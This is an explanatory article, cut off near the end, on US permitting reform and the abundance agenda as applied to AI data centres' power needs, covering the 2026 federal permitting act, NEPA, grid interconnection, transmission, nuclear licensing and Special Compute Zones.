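# Permitting reform and the abundance agenda as a field of work in AI policy

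## The abundance agenda and why AI's need for power drew it in

Permitting is the set of approvals a project needs from public bodies before anyone can build or run it, and permitting reform is the effort to make those approvals quicker or fewer. In the United States, permitting reform has become a field of work within AI policy. The companies that train and run AI models need compute (computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it), and data centres need electricity in amounts the American power system has not had to add for decades. Some people in AI policy therefore work on power plants, transmission lines and reactors. They draw on the abundance agenda, a programme of making essential goods plentiful by removing obstacles to building and strengthening government's ability to deliver. On 3 December 2026, the president signed a major federal permitting law, the Bipartisan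 American Affordability and Jobs Act (H.R. 2347, the 2026 permitting act).

### The argument of *Abundance*

The best-known statement of the abundance agenda is *Abundance* (2025), by Ezra Klein, a columnist at the New York Times, and Derek Thompson, then a staff writer at The Atlantic. Writing mainly for their fellow liberals, they argue that the United States lacks homes, energy and infrastructure because of choices that Americans and their governments made, and that other choices would end the shortages. Their thesis, which they admit sounds too simple, is that the country should "build and invent more of what we need".

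The economic part of the argument is that subsidies raise prices when supply cannot grow. For decades Democrats helped people pay for housing, college and health insurance through vouchers, grants and credits, but paid less attention to whether anyone was producing more of what the money was meant to buy. The median American home cost 2.2 times the average annual income in 1950 and 6 times by 2020. Republicans usually reply that government should drop the subsidy and leave the market alone. Klein and Thompson accept this for virtual-reality headsets but reject it for housing, education and medicine, because they think access to those is a matter of justice.

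Klein and Thompson argue that procedure keeps supply from growing. The post-war building boom polluted the air and water, and Congress responded with environmental laws that did a great deal of good. Opponents of solar farms and rail lines now use the same laws to stop them. Klein and Thompson think liberals came to judge public decisions by whether officials followed the right steps, and lost sight of whether anything got built. In *Notes on Abundance*, a chapter-by-chapter summary, the computer scientist Gasarch picks out the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The law was meant to revive an industry, but its drafters and administrators added aims on hiring, union labour and the environment. Each aim was reasonable alone, but together they hindered the law's main purpose.

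The book asks government to do more as well as block less, and a reader can accept one half without the other. Klein and Thompson blame "a right that fought the government and a left that hobbled it". Their favourite success is Operation Warp Speed, the federal effort that produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year. Officials funded several vaccine technologies at once, promised to buy the results and sped up approval. Their example of failure is nuclear power. The country started and finished only three new reactors between 1973 and 2024, which they attribute to a federal government that weighed risk badly. Noah Kazis, who reviewed the book for The Guardian, praised its clarity but complained that it does not specify which procedural barriers should go.

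The ideas are older than the book. The economist Miles Kimball was writing about "supply-side liberalism" on his blog in 2012, and the law professor Nicholas Bagley criticized liberals' attachment to process in a 2019 article, "The Procedure Fetish". Progress studies, a movement that tries to understand how societies become richer and more inventive and how to speed that up, contributed an interest in technology. Klein called for a "supply-side progressivism" in September 2021. Thompson popularized the phrase "abundance agenda" in a January 2022 Atlantic essay, written during the pandemic's shortages.

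AI has a small part in Klein and Thompson's book. They open with a sketch of life in 2050, in which AI has shortened the working week and the public shares in its profits, and they hope for AI tutors that adapt to each child. Gasarch's notes include only one sentence on electricity, from the chapter on deploying inventions: AI uses a great deal of energy, so the country needs more clean energy soon. Others had already made the detailed case for treating AI's power supply as an abundance problem.

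### The Institute for Progress

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, opened in January 2022, the same month Thompson's essay was published. Its infrastructure team works on permitting and energy, and its emerging technology team works on AI. IFP combined the two subjects in *Compute in America*, a series that began in June 2024, nine months before *Abundance* was published. The series had three goals: to build AI's computing infrastructure in the United States, to use new energy technologies to do it, and to develop security technology to protect AI models from theft. Brian Potter wrote the first part, on how engineers build a data centre. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the second, on AI's future power demand, and the third, in early 2025, on what the federal government should do.

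Fist and Datta of the Institute for Progress argue that data centres for training AI models can go wherever there is power, whereas those that answer users' questions work best near the users. If new power is slow to arrive in the United States, they expect companies to build training sites in places such as the Gulf states, which offer cheap fuel and sovereign wealth. They think the United States would then lose some of the economic gain and much of its ability to protect the models from theft. They therefore propose Special Compute Zones, where Washington would give AI firms faster permits and power in return for strict security.

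### Why speed matters more than price

The whole plan rests on a claim about what AI companies will pay for, and Fist and Datta support it with a sum. Building a data centre around Nvidia's H100, for some time the standard chip for AI, cost about $45,000 per chip. Spread over a working life of four years, that is $11,250 a year. The chip draws 700 watts at its peak. They assume that it runs at 80% of that, that cooling and other overheads add a quarter, and that industrial electricity costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

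0.7 kW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 ≈ $552 a year

Electricity therefore adds about 5% to the yearly cost of the hardware. The hardware costs about $940 a month and the power $46, so leaving a chip idle for one month wastes as much money as twenty months of electricity would cost. If a company could get power sooner by paying double for it throughout the chip's life, the extra cost would be about $2,200, and the company would come out ahead if the power arrived more than ten weeks earlier.

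This calculation dates from early 2025 and its $45,000 figure comes from a December 2023 estimate. Nvidia has since released successors to the H100, but electricity is still a small share of the cost in a newer model from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. The model covers a data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems and drawing one gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, and Epoch's assumptions about prices and usage imply an electricity bill of around $590 million, or 7%. The share depends on how long the equipment lasts. If it lasts three years, the annual total rises to $13 billion and electricity falls below 5%. A seven-year life lowers the total to $7 billion and raises the share to a little over 8%.

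However, the argument counts only the cost of chips that a company has already bought and cannot switch on. A company that foresees the delay can buy its chips later, but it then loses sales and falls behind its rivals. Those losses may be worse, though they can't be worked out from listed prices.

Companies' actions are better evidence. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) with data up to early 2025, ranks the wait for electricity, or "speed-to-power", far above the price of power or access to land. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, a new site could wait up to seven years for electricity, longer than the four-year life that Fist and Datta give a chip. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI rented mobile gas generators instead of waiting for the grid, though their electricity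 costs far more per unit than a large power station's. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

Because their chips are expensive, companies also try to run them day and night, which requires either firm power, meaning electricity that is available at any hour whatever the weather, or a lot of batteries. The United States has added little firm power. Its rated generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and the time of the CSIS paper, but much of the growth was wind and solar, while coal plants closed. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, counts on only 13% of a solar farm's rated output when demand peaks, compared with 95% for a nuclear plant. When the CSIS analysts applied PJM's discounts to the whole country, the growth since 2010 disappeared, which few people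 had noticed while demand was flat.

Data centres may not strictly need round-the-clock power. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times. On Fist and Datta's figures, a quarter of a percent of a chip's yearly capital cost is $28, so a few hours of idleness would be trivial, though a month would be ruinous. Ostrovsky adds that companies would already be doing this if it were easy, but training in particular needs a high and steady supply, and engineers are still at an early stage with the technical problems.

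Permitting explains only part of the delay. When the CSIS analysts wrote, gas turbine manufacturers had order books stretching past 2028, so a developer with every permit would still have had to wait for a turbine. Financing is also difficult. Fist and Datta, of the Institute for Progress, cite payback periods of 9 to 17 years for a gas turbine, which is several generations of chips, so investors have to guess what AI companies will want by then. An approval process of unknown length adds to that risk, and investors ask for a higher return as a result. Fist and Datta therefore ask for federal finance as well as faster permits. Federal finance belongs to the half of the abundance agenda that calls for government to do more.

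CSIS and Ostrovsky disagree about how much depends on reform. The CSIS analysts call electricity the binding constraint on American AI. Ostrovsky thinks supply will "probably" keep up, because companies that can afford the chips can also afford the power, and will buy turbines if they must. The Memphis case fits both views. It suggests that the richest companies will find electricity under almost any rules, and that the rules have more influence on where it comes from, how clean it is and what everyone else pays.

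### How much power

The forecasts differ partly because forecasters count different things. Some give capacity, the most power a site can draw, and others give the energy data centres use over a year. Some cover only AI, while others cover all data centres.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) is the most cited of the industry's own forecasts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected one training run to need a 5 GW data centre in 2028. A handful of American companies working at that scale would need 20 to 25 GW between them, and inference, the everyday running of finished models, would need about as much again or more. The total is roughly 50 GW, which Anthropic also supported with outside estimates. Its figure deserves some caution because Anthropic would buy some of this power and was asking for help to get it, but the semiconductor analysts at SemiAnalysis had already forecast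 56 GW for the United States.

The best source on how much electricity US data centers actually use is *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It estimates this from shipments of servers and chips, because nobody publishes meter readings for the whole industry. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also uses chip sales to estimate global capacity, which is the power that the chips sold so far could draw and is higher than what they do draw.

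| Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, early 2025 | Growth in AI data centres' power use worldwide, 2024 to 2030 | 130 GW |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Capacity for AI in the US by 2028 | at least 50 GW |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Capacity for AI worldwide, end of 2025 | about 30 GW |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | Electricity used by all US data centres in 2024 | 192 TWh (4.7% of US use), an average of 22 GW |
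| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | The same for 2030, forecast | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843), an average of 74 GW |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | Power for US AI data centres by 2030 if the trend holds | 100 GW |

Early forecasts were far too low. A 2023 forecast quoted by Anthropic said AI would need 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028, and Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 is already well above that. Later corrections have gone both up and down. Smith and colleagues slightly lowered the laboratory's estimates for recent years after new data showed fewer chip shipments. Their forecast for 2028 is in the middle of the laboratory's 2024 range. They expect data centres to account for about a third of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. Factories, vehicles and heating make up much of the rest, so faster approval of power lines would be useful even if AI's power demand fell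 short of every forecast here.

Anthropic's expectation about single sites looks less secure. Ostrovsky's example of a giant site due by early 2028 is the 1.7 GW first phase of a Meta data centre. Companies may make up the difference by training one model across several linked sites. The largest sites are growing quickly in any case. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a September 2026 finding that the record power capacity of a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

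### Whether AI belongs in the agenda

Klein and Thompson asked government to act on goods to which everyone should have access. Weeks after their book came out, Kevin Frazier argued in *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish* (2025) that compute is such a good, though this is not obvious. He wrote that universities, charities and start-ups cannot afford the computing power to build AI for schools, hospitals or weather forecasting, and that energy shortages further limit who can build it. He wanted both publicly owned compute and Special Compute Zones. His argument is strongest for public compute, because faster power for the largest companies helps a university only if some of the resulting capacity reaches it at a price it can pay.

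The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, regards the agenda as a convenient justification for those companies' energy demands. Its researchers argue that the companies chose to pursue ever larger models, that the public is being asked to finance that choice, and that data centres use up renewable power that others need. They also point to a real tension over fuel. Klein and Thompson want fossil fuels to fall from 60% of the energy supply to almost nothing, and climate change is one of their main reasons for writing. But Fist and Datta criticised a Biden administration order of January 2025 for requiring clean power at AI sites, because they think gas has to supply much of the power in the near term. Ostrovsky puts the non-renewable share of data centres' energy at roughly 65% in 2026, up from 60% in 2020 and above the 57% of the American grid as a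 whole. Someone who supports the agenda because of climate change could reasonably favour new transmission lines but oppose new gas turbines.

Other people in AI policy work mainly on restriction-focused policy, whose main tool is a limit on building, training, selling or using AI, such as rules that models must meet, export controls on chips, or a pause in development. The term is neutral about whether a given limit is wise. The two groups can overlap, since Fist and Datta's proposal would make faster access to power conditional on security requirements.

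## How permits, power lines and reactors are approved, and what the 2026 law changes

A data centre and its power supply need several separate approvals. A city or county approves the building, a state agency usually issues the air permit for any generators on site, and a utility connects the site to the grid. Federal agencies are involved only when the project uses something they own, pay for or license. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, then requires them to study the environmental effects before they act. Reformers give NEPA more attention than any other statute, although many data centres never need a NEPA study.

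### NEPA from the first step to the lawsuit

NEPA applies to "major Federal actions". A company that builds on private land with its own money and buys power from the existing grid usually needs nothing from a federal agency, so there is no federal action to study. NEPA does apply if the company leases federal land, or if its new power line crosses a national forest and needs a right of way from the Forest Service. A permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill a wetland can also trigger it. Under amendments that Congress made in 2023, a federal loan counts as a major federal action only if the lending agency has enough control over how the borrower uses the money. A gas plant on private land can often avoid NEPA, but a commercial nuclear reactor can't, because it needs a federal licence.

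The agency then chooses one of three levels of review. If the project belongs to a class of actions that normally have no significant effect, the agency applies a categorical exclusion and checks only for anything unusual about the site. If it is unsure, it writes an environmental assessment, which ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to study further. Actions with significant effects need an environmental impact statement. The agency publishes a notice of intent, asks the public and other agencies what it should examine, issues a draft that compares alternatives, takes comments, answers them in a final statement and signs a record of decision. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2014 that about 95% of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were impact statements. Long power lines and large mines tend to need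 impact statements.

Under NEPA, an agency may approve a damaging project even if a less harmful option exists, so long as it has described the damage properly. NEPA lawsuits are therefore about the quality of the study. Opponents argue that the agency overlooked an effect or an alternative, and until December 2026 a judge who agreed could cancel the permit while the agency corrected the study. The Supreme Court had already made these suits harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), when it told judges to defer to agencies about what a study should cover. It held that the study for an oil railway could leave out the drilling at one end and the refining at the other.

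### How long reviews and lawsuits take

Reviews often take five years or more, according to the Associated Press report in MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, found a mean of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5 for impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018. A minority of very slow cases pulls the mean up, and a quarter of the statements took more than six years. The council later put the median for 2024 at a little over two years. Estimates differ because they cover different years and because some people quote the mean, some the median and some the worst cases. The 2023 amendments, which set a two-year limit for impact statements, may explain part of the recent fall. But the official time starts at the notice of intent, and an agency can do months of work before publishing one,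 so a shorter official time doesn't prove that developers wait less.

The best-known evidence on lawsuits comes from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours technological answers to environmental problems. In 2024 it reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and on average 4.2 years passed between the agency's approval and the end of the case. The sample leaves out suits that ended in a lower court, and developers could often keep building during an appeal, so the common claim that a NEPA lawsuit causes a 4.2-year delay is too strong. However, the figure also misses projects that lost their financing because a suit was pending, and the extra pages that agencies add to environmental reviews in the hope of surviving a suit.

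Agencies' 80% win rate is consistent with two interpretations. Reformers take it as a sign that most suits delay lawful projects without any benefit, while defenders of NEPA can reply that agencies win because the threat of a suit makes them careful.

### The 2026 permitting act

The 2026 permitting act changes each step of this procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill as introduced, lists a longer set of exclusions from the definition of a major federal action. According to the Associated Press, the effect is to exempt projects with limited federal involvement. Agencies may also combine categorical exclusions to cover one project, or accept a state or tribal review in place of their own if it serves the same function. The R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) welcomed new exclusions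 for reconductoring (putting better wires on existing lines) and for upgrades to existing gas pipelines. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

The act also tightens the deadlines for reviews. In a critical memo on the bill as introduced, the environmental lawyer Bookbinder (2026) describes its penalties for late reviews. Senior career staff responsible for an overdue review would have to spend at least half of each working week on it, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until it was done. He doubts this is constitutional.

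The largest changes concern lawsuits. The table draws on Bookbinder's memo and on Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), which describes the law as signed. Only Bookbinder mentions the change of court and the limit on issues.

| | Before | 2026 permitting act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Usually six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone whom the action harms, over any issue that someone raised in comments | Only those who commented, and only over issues they raised |
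| Where the case starts | District court | Court of appeals |
| If the study is inadequate | The judge can cancel the permit | The agency corrects the study and the permit stays in force |

Reports differ on the old time limit because there were several. The general limit for suits against the federal government is six years, but Congress had already set limits of two years for large projects under FAST-41, a 2015 fast-track programme, and 150 days for highways. Bookbinder opposes the law but thinks the shorter limit matters little, because environmental groups already sue as fast as they can. His main objection is to the last row of the table. If a project can never lose its permit over a bad study, he argues, an agency has little reason to write a good one. He concedes in a footnote that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA errors, especially after *Seven County*.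 The practical change is therefore smaller than it looks from the table. Agencies already won most cases, and the new rule mainly protects developers and their lenders in the minority of cases that agencies lose.

### Protection for permits already issued

A developer can also lose a permit because a new president dislikes the project. The Institute for Progress' *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (February 2026) argued that no bipartisan deal could pass until Congress addressed this risk, because the party out of power would be voting for faster permits while the president could still deny them to the projects that party cared about. The Democratic negotiators, Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, had broken off talks in December 2025 after the Trump administration moved to suspend offshore wind farms.

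The paper shows, stage by stage, how officials of both parties have obstructed projects. The Biden administration let reviews of gas export terminals take 300 to 500 days, up from 60 under the first Trump administration. In July 2025 the Interior Department began requiring the secretary's personal office to sign off on every wind and solar authorization, including those for access roads. Existing law gave developers little help, since a court had once accepted a ten-year delay as reasonable. Officials could also side with a project's opponents in court and ask the judge to send the permit back to the agency, which is known as voluntary remand.

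The institute backed the FREEDOM Act, a House bill from three Democrats and three Republicans. It would have given agencies 90 days for routine permits, a year for complex ones and two years for projects that need an environmental impact statement. An agency that missed its deadline would have paid the developer between $1,000 and $100,000 a day from its own budget, and a court could have hired a contractor to finish the review. An agency could have revoked a permit only on a court's order, or to prevent a clear and immediate harm that it had no other way to repair. A court could have sent a permit back to an agency at the agency's own request, known as voluntary remand, only if the developer consented.

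The 2026 permitting act has the same aim, and the Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) praised its limits on agencies and its "strong remedies". The provisions cover every kind of project with a non-federal sponsor, so a pipeline gets the same protection as a wind farm. Critics think they go much too far. Bookbinder reads the bill as introduced to mean that no later administration could make a permit's terms stricter under any circumstances, and that the government would struggle to enforce even the existing terms. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, argues more narrowly in its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that the exceptions don't cover a new administration that concludes its predecessor broke the law in issuing the permit. Seventeen state attorneys general also raised legal concerns. C2ES Action (2026),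 a climate advocacy group that supported the bill, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to analyse those concerns and granted that the states had raised "hard questions".

Earthjustice's objection is hard to avoid in any scheme of this kind. A president who wants to stop a wind farm can always claim that its permit was unlawful, so an exception for unlawful permits would allow the same abuse unless a court had to agree first. The FREEDOM Act's exceptions for court orders and urgent harm were one attempt to define when a permit can be revoked, and judges will now have to work out when the 2026 act allows it.

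### How it passed

The House had passed a narrower NEPA bill, the SPEED Act, in December 2025. ClearPath Action, which supports the 2026 act, describes it as building on that bill in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026). Whitehouse and Heinrich negotiated the larger bill with two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, and the four introduced it on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, and two Republicans voted against it (ABC News, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favour according to Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026).

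The bill divided groups that usually work together. Renewable energy companies, oil and gas companies, the Business Roundtable and the AFL-CIO union federation supported it. Most environmental groups and the NAACP opposed it. House members said tribal nations feared that agencies would no longer consult them properly. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said the changes to NEPA had "gone way too far". Senator Jeff Merkley could not get a vote on his amendments. At the time, he and his Oregon colleague wanted to ban data centres on public lands.

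Much of the Democrats' disagreement was about timing. They had just won the midterm elections and would have more power in January, so Merkley and others wanted to wait for a bill that helped clean energy without helping gas. The bill's Democratic supporters thought no better deal was possible under a Republican president, according to DiGangi's *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* (2026). Heatmap's *13 Thoughts About the Permitting Reform Law* (2026) describes the vote as a break between part of the Democratic Party and the environmental groups that used to count on it. Whitehouse and Heinrich stayed away from the signing.

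### Connecting to the grid

Interconnection, rather than NEPA, is what holds up most new power plants. Before a plant can connect, the grid operator has to study whether the network can carry its output and what upgrades the developer must pay for. Applicants wait in a queue, and if one drops out, the operator may have to redo the study for those behind it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 GW of generation and storage in the queues at the end of 2024, more than the capacity of all the power plants in the country, and projects that reached operation had typically waited around five years. Many applications are speculative and will never become power plants. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, ordered operators to study applications in batches and to favour developers who are ready to build. The 2026 act also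 has a section on speeding up the queues.

Large electricity users such as data centres have mostly dealt with the local utility under state rules. In October 2025, the energy secretary asked FERC to write national rules for users above 20 megawatts that connect directly to the transmission system. That December, FERC told the grid operator PJM to write clearer rules for data centres that are located beside a power plant and take power directly from it.

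Who should pay for grid upgrades is also disputed. Utilities commonly spread the cost over all their customers, so households can end up paying for equipment that only a data centre needs. According to *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), a modelling study by the research firm Rhodium Group, the 2026 act prohibits charging other customers for data centres' costs. For an AI company, paying these costs is worthwhile if the power comes sooner. Regulators will have difficulty determining which costs a data centre caused, because a new power line usually serves many users.

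### Power lines between states

States approve most transmission lines, and a state in the middle of a route has little reason to accept a line that mainly helps its neighbours. Approval has long been easier for interstate gas pipelines because FERC can authorize the whole route. Congress gave FERC limited power over transmission lines in 2005, and the 2026 act extends federal authority over lines that cross state borders. The contents list in the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) also includes new planning rules and a ban on rights of first refusal, which let an existing utility claim a new line before others can bid to build it.

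The Cardinal-Hickory Creek line, which runs about 100 miles from Iowa to Wisconsin, is the reformers' favourite example. The regional grid operator approved it in 2011, largely to carry wind power. It needed approval from both states, as well as federal permission to cross the Mississippi through roughly a mile of a national wildlife refuge. The federal impact statement took from 2016 to 2019, and conservation groups sued in 2020. The companies built nearly all of the line while the case continued, but a judge blocked the crossing in March 2024, and the line did not carry power until that September.

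The 2026 act would have shortened some of this, because a court could no longer have stopped the project over its impact statement. But the groups also sued under the law that protects wildlife refuges, and Bookbinder notes that judges can still halt a project under statutes other than NEPA, though the plaintiff now has to show a stronger case. The five years between the grid operator's approval and the start of the federal study also weren't due to NEPA.

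King and colleagues modelled the bill's first version and expect it to nearly triple the rate at which companies build lines between regions, compared with the last decade or more. They project 17 to 249 GW of extra clean power by 2040 and household bills $50 to $78 a year lower, partly because of the rule on data-centre costs. The range for clean power is so wide that the outcome must depend heavily on other conditions. The transmission reforms are the least opposed part of the law. St. John (2026) reports in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that even environmental groups that fought the bill call these reforms vital.

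### Nuclear licensing

A company that wants to build a reactor applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission's staff check that the application is complete, then review the safety of the design and the site, while others carry out the NEPA study. An independent committee of experts also examines the safety case. The company can apply in two stages, first for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, or apply for a combined licence that covers both. The two-stage route lets the company start building before the design is final, but the NRC could refuse the operating licence after the company has paid for construction. A company can also get a standard design or a site approved in advance and use that approval in later applications.

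In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to extend the life of existing ones within 12. He also told it to rewrite its rules by November 2026 and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. Supporters think that assumption makes plants expensive for no real gain in safety. Critics worry that a White House timetable weakens the independence that makes the regulator valuable.

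The quickest way to add nuclear power is to reopen closed plants. In August 2025 the NRC returned the Palisades plant in Michigan to operating status, though its owner still had repairs to finish. Constellation plans to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in 2027 to supply Microsoft, and NextEra aims to restart the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in early 2029, with Google as the main customer. Few other closed plants are in good enough condition to restart. For a new reactor design, TerraPower received a construction permit in March 2026, two years after it applied. The 345-megawatt reactor, in Wyoming, still needs an operating licence.

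Licensing explains only part of the delays and high costs of building reactors. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were licensed in 2012, but the second did not enter service until 2024, seven years late. Together they cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two licensed reactors of the same design in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Some of the trouble at these projects came from changes that needed the regulator's approval during construction, but much of it came from unfinished designs, poor management and a lack of experienced builders.

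### Is permitting the main bottleneck?

A rival explanation for the delays is that agencies lack staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that for agencies to do permitting well, Congress must authorize and then appropriate money to restore their capacity. This fits the half of the abundance agenda that calls for a more capable government. The act creates a permitting fund, but its usefulness depends on how much money Congress later puts in it. Deadlines without staff could also make reviews worse, since an official who is short of time can now publish a thin study without endangering the permit.

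Utilities' incentives also contribute to the transmission shortage. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, so it gains from local lines it can build without competition, and it may lose from a long line that brings in cheaper power from someone else's plants. A law that changed only environmental review would therefore have left much of the shortage in place. The Institute for Progress counts utilities' incentives among the problems the act should fix.

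No change to permitting can quickly fix the shortage of gas turbines. Manufacturers have a backlog, so a company that wants to run a data centre on gas at a private site will probably wait longer for its equipment than for any federal approval, and it may not need a NEPA study at all. It still needs approval from the local zoning board, which the federal changes to NEPA do not affect. Federal permitting is a far better explanation for the shortage of long power lines and for delays to wind, solar and geothermal projects on federal land. These lines and projects take years to build even with every permit in hand, so the act can do little for the data centres that AI companies want to open by 2028, but it may help those of the 2030s a good deal.

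## Where data centres are built: federal land, security conditions and local opposition

The federal government owns land where counties have little control over what companies build. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wanted to put some of its proposed Special Compute Zones there. Federal agencies have since begun offering old nuclear-weapons sites for data centres, but without most of the security conditions that IFP wanted in return. Most data centres will be built on private land, where cities and counties still decide whether to allow them, and more of them are refusing.

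### The bargain behind Special Compute Zones

In early 2025, the Institute for Progress proposed Special Compute Zones for AI clusters (groups of computers that work on one job, such as training a model) of at least 5 GW each. That was about 50 times the size of the largest cluster at the time. The government would provide sites, speed up permits, help companies obtain turbines and share the financial risk of new kinds of power plant. The companies would have to protect their models from hackers working for foreign states.

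IFP would offer companies faster access to power in return for stronger security, because it thinks the market supplies too little security. Training a model is very expensive, but someone who steals its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, can run it fairly cheaply. If a hostile government uses the stolen model, the public suffers as well as the company. Yet the company alone bears the expense and delay of preventing the theft, while less careful rivals move ahead. Each company therefore underinvests in security, even if all of them would accept a rule that applied to everyone. IFP considers faster access to power the best inducement because it is the most valuable benefit Washington can offer. Companies also lack the expertise to stop hostile governments, so intelligence agencies would help design the sites, vet staff and test the defences with simulated attacks.

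The bargain works only if the federal offer is better than what a company can arrange for itself. A company that can power a data centre on private land with rented gas turbines can decline the offer and avoid the security rules that come with it. Companies also copy finished models to other data centres to serve customers, and those data centres need protection too.

IFP asked the president for five actions:

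- Appoint an "AI data center czar" to coordinate the agencies.
- Review federal land and existing energy sites to find places where companies could build quickly.
- Use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to speed up permits and the supply of equipment.
- Create categorical exclusions from NEPA so that federal loans could pay for design work and early purchases before the study of the whole power plant was complete.
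- Launch security programmes and make strong security a condition of federal help.

The proposal to use the Defense Production Act goes furthest. One part of the act lets the president prioritise chosen orders, so an AI site could get a turbine sooner, but this adds no turbines and another buyer would wait longer. Another part allows federal lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thought this might let officials waive NEPA reviews and override state and local rules, including zoning. It also suggested keeping reviews of classified projects secret, which would leave opponents with less to challenge in court. IFP acknowledged that projects under the act had always gone through NEPA, so courts might not accept the broader reading of the lending provision.

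### What two presidents adopted

President Biden's order of 14 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), came shortly before IFP's proposal. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each and lease them for data centres able to train the most advanced models. Construction was to begin by January 2026, with full operation by the end of 2027. Companies had to buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, follow federal security standards that covered model weights, and sign an agreement letting the government's AI Safety Institute help assess their models for national-security risks.

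IFP welcomed the order but made three criticisms. First, the order offered federal land, where building usually triggers a NEPA review, without a full plan for permits or for the turbine shortage. Second, its clean-power requirement excluded gas plants unless they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide, which almost none did. Third, IFP thought the security terms were too weak to stop the most capable attackers.

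President Trump's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, signed on 23 July 2025, revoked Biden's order. A data centre qualifies with 100 megawatts of new demand, so the new order covers far smaller projects than IFP had in mind. The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on the same day.

| What IFP wanted | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
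| One official in charge | Several departments share the work | Several departments share the work |
| Federal land | Adopted | Adopted, with polluted industrial sites added |
| Defense Production Act for permits and turbines | Absent | Absent |
| New NEPA exclusions | No full plan for permits, in IFP's view | Adopted and widened |
| Federal finance for power | Companies pay the costs | Adopted: loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
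| Gas as well as clean power | Only with carbon capture | Adopted, with coal too |
| Security as a condition of help | Adopted, but too weak for IFP | Dropped |

Trump went further on NEPA than IFP had asked. IFP wanted exclusions for early costs such as design work, whereas Trump's order presumes that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger NEPA.

Trump's order left out the security conditions on companies. It doesn't require them to protect model weights or let the government test models. Agencies can still write such terms into a lease, but the order doesn't tell them to. The plan, whose full text is archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), addresses security in other ways. It would keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure and set new standards for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. For commercial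 models, it recommends that officials work with developers to guard against hackers and disloyal staff. A further order in June 2026 kept to this approach. Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* describes that order as preferring voluntary cooperation to mandates. IFP therefore got much of what it wanted from the government, but without the security conditions that were supposed to justify it.

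It is hard to tell how much influence IFP had. It sent the zones proposal to the White House when officials asked for ideas for the Action Plan, but Biden's order had already offered federal land. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a hostile article from early 2026, points to personal connections, naming Dean Ball as the plan's author and noting that he spoke at the Abundance 2025 conference. The conference took place after the plan came out, so his appearance is better evidence of shared views than of influence.

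### Federal sites by late 2026

The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025, before Trump's order. Two former uranium enrichment plants, in Ohio and Kentucky, have made the most progress.

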